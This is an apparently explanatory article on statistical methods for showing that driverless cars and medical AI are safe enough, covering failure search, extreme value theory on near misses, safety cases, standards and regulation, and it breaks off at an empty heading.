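Nobody could check the track results the same way, because that would take more than 20 million ordinary tests. The track tests used a real Lincoln running Autoware, surrounded by virtual vehicles, so they didn't show whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles. None of these driving studies varied the weather or the light.

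Testing with a surrogate can also miss some faults. In the 2021 study, vehicles behave normally whenever the surrogate predicts no danger, so a fault that occurs only at those moments appears no more often than in plain simulation. If such a fault causes 1 crash in 10 million runs, 87,400 runs have less than a 1 per cent chance of including such a crash. The surrogate used similar driving rules to the first car in the study, which should have made that car easier to test, but the method also worked for the second car, which had learned to drive in a different way.

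Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* says that dense reinforcement learning can reduce the required testing miles by 99.99 per cent. This reduction doesn't apply to the road data needed to model how often human drivers do dangerous things.

### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to fix a car may only need examples of its failures, preferably the most likely ones. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers also use on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, treats the search for these examples as a game. At each step, a program adds a disturbance *a*, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle, and receives a reward of log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the probability of that disturbance. If the simulation ends without a collision, the program receives a penalty, which is larger if the vehicles stayed farther apart.

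If successive disturbances are independent, adding the logarithms of their probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So once the program can cause collisions, it gets the highest reward for finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to one. The reward does little to encourage a search for other kinds of failure.

Diffusion-based failure sampling is designed to find more varied failures. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into examples like those in its training data. Engineers use one to generate sequences of disturbances, keep those that bring the vehicles closest together, retrain the model on them and repeat. The model gradually learns to produce a range of dangerous sequences instead of a single best one.

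*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried both methods on commercial software for driverless trucks. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the study and employs three of the authors. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the methods could add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At a distance of 50 metres, the typical error along the road was 2 metres.

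| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 per cent | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | about 3 per cent | $0.518 |

The 94.6 per cent figure measures how good the program had become at causing collisions, so it is very weak evidence of how often the truck would crash in use. Applying the rule of three to the 2,000 plain runs gives an upper bound of about 0.15 per cent on the collision probability in this scenario with ordinary random errors.

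Adaptive stress testing took far less computation per collision, but its collisions were similar to one another and much less likely under the assumed errors. Diffusion-based sampling produced only nine collisions, but they were more varied and more probable. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to avoid the other vehicle, which Warner and colleagues consider physically impossible. They attribute the other five to the planning software.

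Their error model also affects which failures look likely. It assigns a probability to each moment's error separately, so it gives an extremely low probability to an error that persists in one direction for several seconds, even though a badly aligned sensor could easily produce one. The researchers based the model on a safety specification rather than measurements from a real sensor, and didn't test whether the failures would occur on a real truck.

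Engineers can use a search as the first stage of an estimate. Once they have found several kinds of failure, they can build a sampler that covers all of them, add some ordinary runs as a precaution, and calculate the weighted average. The estimate still depends on the search having found the important kinds of failure.

### When a search finds nothing

An engineer can calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from 2,000 failure-free runs of plain simulation because the runs represent ordinary conditions. A similar calculation wouldn't be valid for 300 failure-free runs of adaptive stress testing, because the program chooses each disturbance partly based on what it has already tried and may have spent all 300 runs on variations of one harmless sequence.

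The result can also depend on the search settings. Warner and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much the program changes after each round of experience. With the same truck and scenario, the program caused collisions in 96 per cent of its training runs at a rate of 0.0003, but in only 3 per cent at 0.001 or 0.00005. An engineer who had chosen one of those last two rates might, by chance, have found no collisions and concluded that the truck was safe.

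A search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety if the engineer has shown that the same search can find known faults. Waymo, for example, could test its search on the software release that sent its cars past stopped school buses. If the search found that fault in 19 of 20 attempts, a later search that found nothing would be good evidence that the fault had not returned. It would be weaker evidence that the software had no other faults, especially ones that appear only under a disturbance the search program can't create. The truck search could change only the perceived position of one vehicle, so it could not have found a failure caused by misreading a traffic sign.

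### Keeping the scenarios plausible

A program that is rewarded only for crashes will produce implausible ones, such as five drivers swerving into the tested car at once. Adaptive stress testing discourages this by also rewarding likely disturbances. O'Kelly and colleagues instead limited how far the sampler could move from ordinary traffic. The sampler learned to box in the tested car and to make the vehicles behind that car about 20 per cent faster.

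*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic and penalises the search for departing from that traffic. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)) over the generated scenarios, where *q* is their distribution and *P* is that of the model's ordinary traffic. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the generated scenarios become less typical. The search changes the behaviour of only a few vehicles, and a small language model checks that each is on a drivable part of the road, could plausibly cross the tested car's path, and is not parked out of the way.

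Guo and colleagues report finding more collisions than the best competing methods, with improvements of 9 per cent on one set of driving data and up to 21 per cent on another. If the penalty is too weak, engineers waste time on crashes that would never happen, and if it is too strong, the search produces only mild variations on ordinary traffic.

These controls can also exclude real dangers that are missing from the recordings. In the 2021 highway study, a manoeuvre that human drivers never made in the data has a probability of zero, so the simulation will never produce it. In October 2023, a pedestrian was thrown into the path of a Cruise driverless car, an event that a model trained on earlier traffic recordings would probably have treated as implausible.

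## Predicting crashes from near misses

A near miss is a dangerous event that ends without a crash. Near misses happen in real traffic, so engineers can study them without deciding which simulated scenarios are plausible. They are also much more common than crashes. A fleet that crashes once in a million miles might have a thousand near misses over the same distance. If engineers knew how the two rates were related, they could estimate the crash rate sooner, perhaps before the first crash.

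### Measuring how close a car came

Engineers calculate time to collision by dividing the gap between two road users by the speed at which it is closing. A car that is 12 metres behind a lorry and travelling 8 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Engineers usually record the lowest value in each encounter. If the two road users are not on a collision course, the time to collision is infinite, however narrowly they miss each other. When paths cross, a more useful measure is post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

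Neither measure shows how hard a collision would be to avoid. A car 3 metres behind another and closing at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, as does a car 30 metres behind and closing at 20 m/s. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, the first car has to brake at 0.7 m/s² to avoid a collision, and the second has to brake ten times as hard. Åsljung (2017) found in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* that measures based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable predicted crashes better than measures based on the collision itself. One measure of the first kind is the brake threat number, which is the braking a car needs as a share of the braking available.

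Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* that time to collision and post-encroachment time are calculated for two road users at a time, so they can miss dangers that involve several road users or a blocked view.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

The simplest way to predict crashes is to assume a fixed ratio of crashes to near misses. But engineers need crash records to estimate that ratio, and the ratio for human drivers may be wrong for an automated car that reacts faster or follows more closely.

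Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, can be used to estimate crash risk without crash records. Engineers use it to design sea walls, for example by estimating the highest water level in the next 100 years from 10 years of measurements. One version divides the record into blocks, such as years, and uses only the highest value in each. This wastes data if several extreme events fall in the same block, so traffic researchers often use every event beyond a chosen threshold instead.

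Suppose the threshold is a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and let *y* be how far below it a near miss goes. A near miss at 1.1 seconds has *y* = 0.4, and a crash has *y* = 1.5. If the threshold is extreme enough and some general mathematical conditions hold, the probability that a near miss goes at least as far as *y* is approximately

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto formula. The scale, σ, describes how far near misses typically go past the threshold, and the shape, ξ, describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more extreme. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). When ξ is negative, no near miss can go further than σ/|ξ| past the threshold.

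For example, suppose a car's time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds once every 1,000 miles, and the scale is 0.3 seconds. The predicted crash rate then depends on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Near misses below 1 second, per 100 | Near misses below 0.5 seconds, per 100 | Share that end in a crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 3.6 | 1 in 148 | 7 |
| −0.1 | 16 | 1.7 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
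| −0.2 | 13 | 0.4 | none | 0 |

With a shape of −0.2, a near miss can go at most 0.3/0.2, or 1.5 seconds, past the threshold, so the time to collision can approach zero but the car never crashes. The three shapes predict fairly similar numbers of ordinary near misses, so an engineer would have trouble telling them apart with 100 near misses from 100,000 miles. If the true shape is −0.1, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.28 to 0.08, so the data would be consistent both with 7 crashes per million miles and with none.

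After a million miles and 1,000 near misses, the interval for the shape would narrow to about −0.16 to −0.04. With error in the scale included, the interval for the crash rate would be roughly 0.3 to 3.3 per million miles. An engineer who ignored the near misses and counted one crash over the same distance would have an interval of 0.03 to 5.6. In this example, near misses from one million miles provide only about as much information as counting crashes over 2.6 million miles. If crashes were rarer, using near misses would save more driving, but the engineer would have to extrapolate further beyond the data.

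These intervals also assume that the engineer chose a suitable threshold. The formula may not fit if the threshold includes too many mild events, and random error is large if it includes too few events. Engineers often try several thresholds and look for a range where the estimated shape stays steady. Åsljung says this is difficult in practice and often relies on experience.

### Checks against recorded crashes

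Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) reported an early test in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*. They wanted a method for automated vehicles but tried it on 250,000 km (about 155,000 miles) of human driving so that they could compare the result with ordinary crash statistics. American drivers would average only about half a police-reported crash over that distance. The researchers judged their estimates for rear-end collisions "reasonable" against the statistics.

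But they found two ways of fitting the model that gave different answers. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung considers this plausible because the drivers were trained test drivers. That may be right, but comparing the result with crash statistics is a weak test of the method if a mismatch can also count as a success.

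Researchers are still working on how to choose the threshold. In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) chose it by weighing several criteria, then estimated the average time between failures from brake threat numbers in Volvo field data.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) made a more detailed comparison with recorded crashes in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five Leeds junctions with traffic lights, controlling the vehicles with a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They ran an hour of morning rush-hour traffic five times at each junction, fitted the generalised Pareto formula to the near misses, and compared the predictions with police records of crashes between vehicles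 from 2021 to 2023.

They fitted the formula in two ways, either separately to each of the five runs, averaging the predictions, or once to all five runs together. The results for four of the junctions were:

| Junction | Recorded crashes per year (95 per cent interval) | Prediction from separate fits | Prediction from one combined fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
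| C | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| D | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| E | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

At the five junctions, every prediction from the separate fits fell within the interval for recorded crashes, compared with three from the combined fits. The average error was 0.61 crashes a year for the separate fits and 0.56 for the combined fits. Both methods correctly identified D as the most dangerous of the four junctions in the table.

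However, the intervals are so wide that this test is easy to pass. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all four intervals in the table, with an average error of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the separate fits. That guess benefits from hindsight, but it shows how little we can learn about the method's accuracy from three years of crash records.

The two predictions for junction B differ by a factor of more than 100, although they come from the same simulated traffic. The combined fit has a scale of 0.40 and a shape of −0.28, so the worst near miss it allows goes about 1.43 seconds past the threshold of 1.40 seconds. That is barely enough for a crash, so a small change in the shape could greatly change the prediction. At junction C, the estimated shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulated hours.

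The researchers also multiplied the rush-hour rate by all 8,760 hours in a year. Traffic is much lighter at night, so this probably overstates the annual number of crashes, while the police records probably understate it. A prediction that looks accurate may therefore depend partly on errors that cancel out.

The simulator produced some crashes, but they were useless for prediction. Counting them directly gave 47,304 a year at junction D and none at two of the other junctions in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the network's training data contained plenty of near misses but few or no crashes. A simulator can therefore produce fairly realistic near misses but not realistic crashes.

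### Crashes without a near miss

Extreme value theory can predict crashes only if they are more extreme versions of the near misses in the data. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states this assumption as a requirement that the process be smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. The assumption is plausible for many crashes between human drivers. A driver who looks away for half a second may have to brake hard, and one who looks away for two seconds may crash, with every degree of danger in between.

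Software can fail more abruptly. Suppose a car usually brakes promptly for pedestrians, but once in a million miles it fails to detect a pedestrian in its path and hits them without braking. In the earlier example with a shape of −0.1, this would raise the crash rate from 1 to 2 per million miles. But 100,000 miles of driving would have a 90 per cent chance of including no such failure, and the 100 near misses from late braking would contain no evidence of it.

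A car might not record a near miss with a pedestrian it hasn't detected, even if the pedestrian had to jump clear, because engineers often calculate time to collision from the car's own sensor data. A car can also detect a pedestrian without predicting a collision. Uber's test car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg more than four seconds before its software determined that a collision was imminent, so a log of the software's predictions would have shown little danger for most of that time. Roadside cameras or a separate set of sensors could record more near misses, but only where engineers have installed them.

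Betschinske and colleagues describe the same kind of calculation for missed detections as the earlier one for school buses, but here each encounter is with a pedestrian in the car's path. This calculation doesn't require engineers to assume that a missed pedestrian is an extreme case of late braking.

Engineers can also partly check whether the near misses follow a smooth pattern by fitting the formula to the milder ones and predicting how many should fall below 0.5 seconds. With a shape of −0.1, the formula predicts about 17 of 1,000 near misses. If there were 40, it would be underestimating the number of severe near misses. But a good match at 0.5 seconds doesn't prove that the pattern continues to a collision, and the check can't find failures that produce no near misses.

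Near misses are therefore more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. A sudden increase is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody can convert it into a reliable crash rate. Waiting for crashes to reveal the same danger would usually take longer, and people could be hurt in the meantime. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed monitoring a released fleet for near misses. In an invented example, this significantly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe system, compared with waiting for crashes.

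### Why disengagement counts are weaker evidence

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from an automated car or the system hands back control. California has required companies to report disengagements every year, including those caused by technical failures or needed for safety. The counts are easy to compare, and a company whose drivers seldom take over might seem to have the safer car.

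But a takeover doesn't show whether the car would have crashed. Suppose one company's drivers take over once every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 100 of those takeovers prevents a crash. Without the drivers, its cars would have 10 additional crashes per million miles. Another company's drivers take over only once every 10,000 miles, but 1 in 5 of those takeovers prevents a crash, so without them its cars would have 20 additional crashes per million miles.

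The count also depends on the drivers and the roads. If a company tells drivers to wait longer before intervening, or tests on easier roads, the count will fall even if the software stays the same. A driver who doesn't notice a danger won't take over, so the most serious failures may be missing from the count. Unlike time to collision, a count doesn't measure how close each event came to a crash, so engineers can't extrapolate from it with extreme value theory.

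Even the trend can be hard to interpret. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) examines disengagements of Waymo cars with test drivers in San Francisco. For one group of cars, disengagements attributed to software problems became more frequent at first, then much less frequent after about six months. The standard model of improving reliability fitted the data too poorly to make a forecast, and the study had no information about software versions.

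Disengagements attributed to perception problems showed no such improvement. After the first 100 days, each car averaged about one of these every four years, and the rate per mile rose at higher mileages. The cars seemed to be getting better, staying the same or getting worse, depending on the type of disengagement and whether the researchers measured exposure in days or miles.

Individual takeovers can still be useful because engineers can simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, as Waymo did when it checked its collection of test scenarios. This gives them a possible collision or a measurable near miss instead of just a count. The result is only as accurate as the simulator, and it leaves out any danger that neither the car nor its driver detected.

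## Deciding on release when some risk is unmeasured

A company that wants to release a driverless car may have millions of road miles, thousands of scenario tests, a simulated crash rate and a log of near misses. Each of these leaves something out. The miles include few serious crashes, the simulator may be biased, and some failures come without any near miss. The company and its regulator still have to decide whether the car can carry passengers. One way to bring the evidence together is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

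### A safety case for freeways

A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones that engineers can test. Suppose a company whose robotaxis have a good record on city streets wants to take passengers onto the freeways of one city. Its main claim is that the cars will be at least as safe there as an attentive human driver. It might support this with four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Observation that would defeat it |
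|---|---|---|---|
| The car seldom crashes in ordinary freeway traffic | 10 million supervised miles, with every takeover re-simulated | The simulator correctly shows what the car would have done | Significantly more crashes than predicted in the first months |
| It enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes | 3,000 different closures with no entry | Future closures resemble those in the test | A car enters a closed lane |
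| It can stop safely after a fault | 300 staged faults with no stop in a traffic lane | There is usually a shoulder within reach | A car stops in a traffic lane beside a usable shoulder |
| Few surprises are of unfamiliar kinds | A Good–Turing estimate of 0.4 per cent | Next month's traffic resembles the log | New kinds make up more than 1 per cent of surprises |

These kinds of evidence can't replace one another. Ten million miles may include few closed lanes, and handling closures well is no evidence that the car can cope with a failed sensor at 65 mph. The company also can't stage only the hardest faults and assume that a car that handles them would handle easier ones, because most of the autopilots Li and colleagues tested didn't follow that pattern.

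Safety engineers call observations like those in the last column defeaters. The company should choose its defeaters before release, because after an incident it will be tempted to find reasons not to count that incident. The first Waymo to drive into a closed construction zone in April 2026 would have defeated the second claim.

Doubts about the separate claims add up. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims may be only 80 per cent sure that all four are true. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole case, the assessor may need to be almost 99 per cent sure of each claim.

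A company can also write a convincing safety case for a dangerous system. The Royal Air Force had one for the Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes checking each claim separately, including whether the company has a proper procedure to support the claim and followed it. This would help expose missing evidence, but an assessor could still overlook a danger that no claim covered.

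### What the standards require

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups: known and safe, known and hazardous, unknown and hazardous, and unknown and safe. A school bus half hidden by a lorry is an unknown hazardous scenario if the car would drive past the bus and nobody knows it would. Once engineers find the problem, the scenario becomes known and hazardous, and a fix that works makes it known and safe. The manufacturer has to show that the remaining risk from both hazardous groups is acceptable.

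Engineers can test known scenarios one by one. Betschinske and colleagues report that for unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars after release, for example to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

The standard includes a worked example for automatic emergency braking. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the manufacturer starts with how often human drivers have such collisions. Suppose a country's drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 2 million rear-end collisions, or one every 1.5 million miles. With a safety factor of 2, the manufacturer would accept at most one needless braking every 3 million miles. Under the Poisson model, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this limit takes about 9 million miles without a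 needless braking.

The same calculation for deaths in a driverless car gives hundreds of millions of miles of testing. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that self-driving cars that can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. That amount of testing may be practical, but the calculation in ISO 21448 doesn't support it.

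UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to the whole driverless product, including its maintenance and any remote assistants. The company has to write a safety case, have it independently assessed, and track measurements in service that could show a claim is wrong. The standard's long lists of hazards make it harder to overlook one. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to specify what each component must do safely, justify their choice of training and test data, and argue that the component's remaining errors are acceptable. For closed lanes, an assessor using UL 4600 might check how the company learns of new closures, while one using ISO/PAS 8800 might check whether the training images include cones at night. Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

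### Three definitions of safe enough

A car could be acceptable because it is safer than the average human driver, because it is safer than an attentive one, or because it poses no unreasonable risk in any stratum. A car can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose two cars have these injury crash rates per million miles:

| | Share of miles | Average driver | Attentive driver | Car A | Car B |
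|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99.9 per cent | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Freeway construction zones | 0.1 per cent | 10 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Overall | | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

Car A is safer overall than both the average driver and an attentive driver, but in construction zones it crashes ten times as often as the average driver. Car B is safer than the average driver both inside and outside construction zones, but less safe overall than an attentive driver. Choosing car A would prevent more injuries in total, but would put people who work on freeways at greater risk.

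The average driver is the easiest benchmark to measure because crash records already exist. To use an attentive driver as the benchmark, engineers need a model like Waymo's, because police don't record how far attentive people drive.

The third criterion protects people who face an unusual danger, but it is the hardest to test. If a good car has a 95 per cent chance of passing in each of 100 strata, and the results are independent, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing in all of them. A manufacturer could make the test easier by using fewer, broader strata, so the regulator should approve the strata in advance.

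ISO 21448 lets manufacturers choose among several principles for accepting risk. One, a positive risk balance, requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Another, ALARP, requires the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as is reasonable. Car A would probably satisfy the first principle, but it would fail the second if the company could cheaply keep it out of construction zones.

### What regulators require

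In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving. Their technical requirements are similar, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country must decide whether to put it into national law, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says a country that declines must explain why in writing.

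The official notification of the UN Regulation, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month.

The regulation requires a safety case showing that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Proposed guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to define the competent and careful driver, as long as they explain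 their choice. Two manufacturers could therefore make the same claim using different benchmarks, so a regulator would have to compare the benchmarks before comparing the cars.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, but the regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million hours without a death.

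The rules originally allowed no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to the UK Government. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours, so manufacturers have to support the claim mostly with other evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commission removed the limit for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves.

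In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that don't specifically address driverless systems, and the states decide whether the cars may operate, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). California issues separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and public service. In 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring companies to test passenger cars for at least 50,000 miles before moving from one permit to the next. Even with no crashes, 50,000 miles can rule out only crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 18 times human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. The department could detect a very dangerous car from this mileage but would need other evidence to establish that a car is safe.

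Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices give the department a record of some failures that don't cause a crash. The department can then restrict a permit without suspending it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### The cost of waiting

Regulators can also cause deaths by waiting too long. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of the hundreds of futures they simulated, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is partly because the safer cars start replacing human drivers sooner, and partly because companies can use experience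 on the road to improve them.

The argument is persuasive if the cars really are 10 per cent safer, but nobody could establish that from deaths before release. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, it would take about 51 billion miles, or roughly 245 years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. The decision therefore depends on a belief about the car. Suppose an assessor is 70 per cent sure that a car is 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and thinks that if it isn't, it is 20 per cent more dangerous. Over a billion miles, in which human drivers would cause about 11 deaths, the assessor should expect release to save only about 0.1 lives. If the assessor is only 60 per cent sure, they should expect about 0.2 extra deaths.

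The people who die may also be different. A car that is 10 per cent safer might prevent 40 of every 100 deaths and cause 30 new ones, some of them among pedestrians who never chose to use the car.

One bad crash can also delay the benefits. After the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise lost its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. A company can avoid part of this problem without waiting for a nearly perfect car by releasing the car only where the evidence for its safety is strongest.

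### Limiting exposure to untested situations

Narrowing the ODD reduces failures by less than it reduces exposure if the remaining situations are harder than those removed. Suppose a company keeps its cars away from every planned freeway closure, which removes 95 per cent of the closures they would otherwise meet. The rest are unplanned, such as lanes that police have just closed after a crash. If the cars fail at 1 in 1,000 planned closures and 1 in 20 unplanned ones, avoiding the planned closures reduces failures at closures by only 28 per cent.

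Staged deployment limits how many people a new fault can affect before the company notices it. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million miles, and the company takes two weeks after the first incident to recognise it and stop the cars. A pilot fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would have about 1.2 incidents on average, including the first, while a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about nine.

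But a small pilot will probably miss a rarer fault. If the fault occurs once in 100 million miles, a ten-week pilot of this size has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. The company should therefore increase its mileage gradually. By the rule of three, if the first stage is free of failures and the next covers *m* times as many miles, the company can't rule out an average of 3*m* failures in the second stage. That average could be as high as 30 if the second stage covers ten times as many miles, but only six if it covers twice as many.

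Waymo introduced its freeway service in stages, starting in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then adding Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News. Expanding city by city gives a company chances to pause, but it works as a safety measure only if the company has decided what result would stop the next expansion.

### Monitors and fallback stops

A run-time monitor checks the car while it drives. It might detect that heavy rain has taken the car outside its ODD, that an image is unlike the training data, or that the planned path crosses a row of cones. If the monitor finds a problem, it can slow the car, request help or trigger a fallback stop.

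The probability that both the driving system and the monitor miss a closed lane is

P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the system has missed)

Suppose the system misses 1 in 1,000 closures, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 when tested on all kinds of closure. The benefit depends on how often the monitor misses the ones that the system has missed:

| Share of the system's misses that the monitor also misses | Closures that both miss | Reduction in failures |
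|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent) | 1 in 100,000 | 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 2,000 | 50 per cent |
| 90 per cent | about 1 in 1,100 | 10 per cent |

A monitor that uses the same cameras and similar training data may be near the bottom of the table, even though it detects 99 per cent of closures overall. Different sensors would help if darkness or glare causes the misses, but less so if both programs misclassify an unusual arrangement of cones.

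Engineers therefore need to test the monitor on closures that the system has missed, and a good system misses few. If the monitor detects all of 30 such closures, they can rule out that it misses more than about 10 per cent of the closures that the system misses. They can then claim that at most 1 in 10,000 closures are missed by both, not the 1 in 100,000 that independence would imply. Even this weaker claim assumes that they know the system's own miss rate exactly.

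Making the monitor more sensitive also produces more false alarms. One needless stop every 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and a car stopped in a freeway lane is dangerous. The fallback can also cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

Engineers usually plan a fallback for one car at a time, but many cars may need to stop at once. CBS News reports that Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. If dozens of cars stop in the same district, they may block emergency vehicles or fill all the safe places to pull over. The safety case needs to include this situation, because testing a single car won't reveal it.

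### What to record after release

Some failures will remain after release, and finding them depends on the records. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the data recorder in the UN rules stores events such as leaving the ODD or starting a fallback stop, and more detailed data around triggers such as collisions. A car that enters a closed lane without recognising that it is closed may produce no such trigger.

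The reporting rules have a similar gap. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a fallback stop that ended in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other traffic during the stop (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A manufacturer could then have many dangerous stops that count as successful.

To make a rare failure useful as evidence, a company should record the software version, the location, the sensor data from before and after the event, what the software detected, what it planned to do, and any response from a monitor or remote assistant. It also needs to record exposure, including miles and encounters for each software version, so that engineers can calculate a failure rate.

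Because a car can fail without detecting it, the company should also have people review a random sample of apparently uneventful encounters. In the earlier example, a fleet with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 illegally passed about 14 stopped school buses in a school year. If none of these triggered an alert, people reviewing a random tenth of all encounters would have about a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one.

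Regulators can find rarer problems by combining reports from several companies. A failure that occurs once in 100 million miles would happen about twice a year in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, but about ten times a year across five such fleets with the same weakness. Proposed UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would treat a performance problem as reportable if it poses an unreasonable risk or goes beyond expected variability. Under that test, each company might reasonably attribute its one or two incidents to chance and not report them, so the regulator would not know that there had been ten in total.

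## Medical AI: rare cases, small subgroups and late outcomes

Developers can use many of the methods for testing driverless cars to test programs that read scans or predict illness, if they count patients instead of miles. In place of an operational design domain (ODD), a medical program has an intended use, which states what it is for and which patients it covers. The strata are disease subtypes, patient groups, and hospitals or scanners. Like operators of driverless fleets, hospitals may need to pool their records to find failures that are rare at any one of them.

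A medical program can miss a disease or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Sensitivity is usually harder to measure because few patients have the disease.

### How many patients a test needs

By the rule of three, a program must correctly flag about 300 patients with a disease, without missing any, to show with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is no higher than 1 per cent. If the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, finding 300 such patients means testing about 3 million people. Showing the same for a subgroup with a tenth of the cases would mean testing about 30 million.

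Real programs often miss far more than 1 per cent of cases, so a test with no misses isn't always a realistic goal. But estimating a miss rate of about 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points still takes about 250 cases, which means testing 2.5 million people if one in 10,000 has the condition.

The same 3 million people would include almost 3 million without the disease, so the developer could measure the false alarm rate precisely. That rate matters a great deal when a disease is rare. Among a million people, 100 would have the disease. A program with 99 per cent sensitivity and specificity would flag 99 of them and about 10,000 healthy people, so only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be ill.

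### Test sets with extra patients

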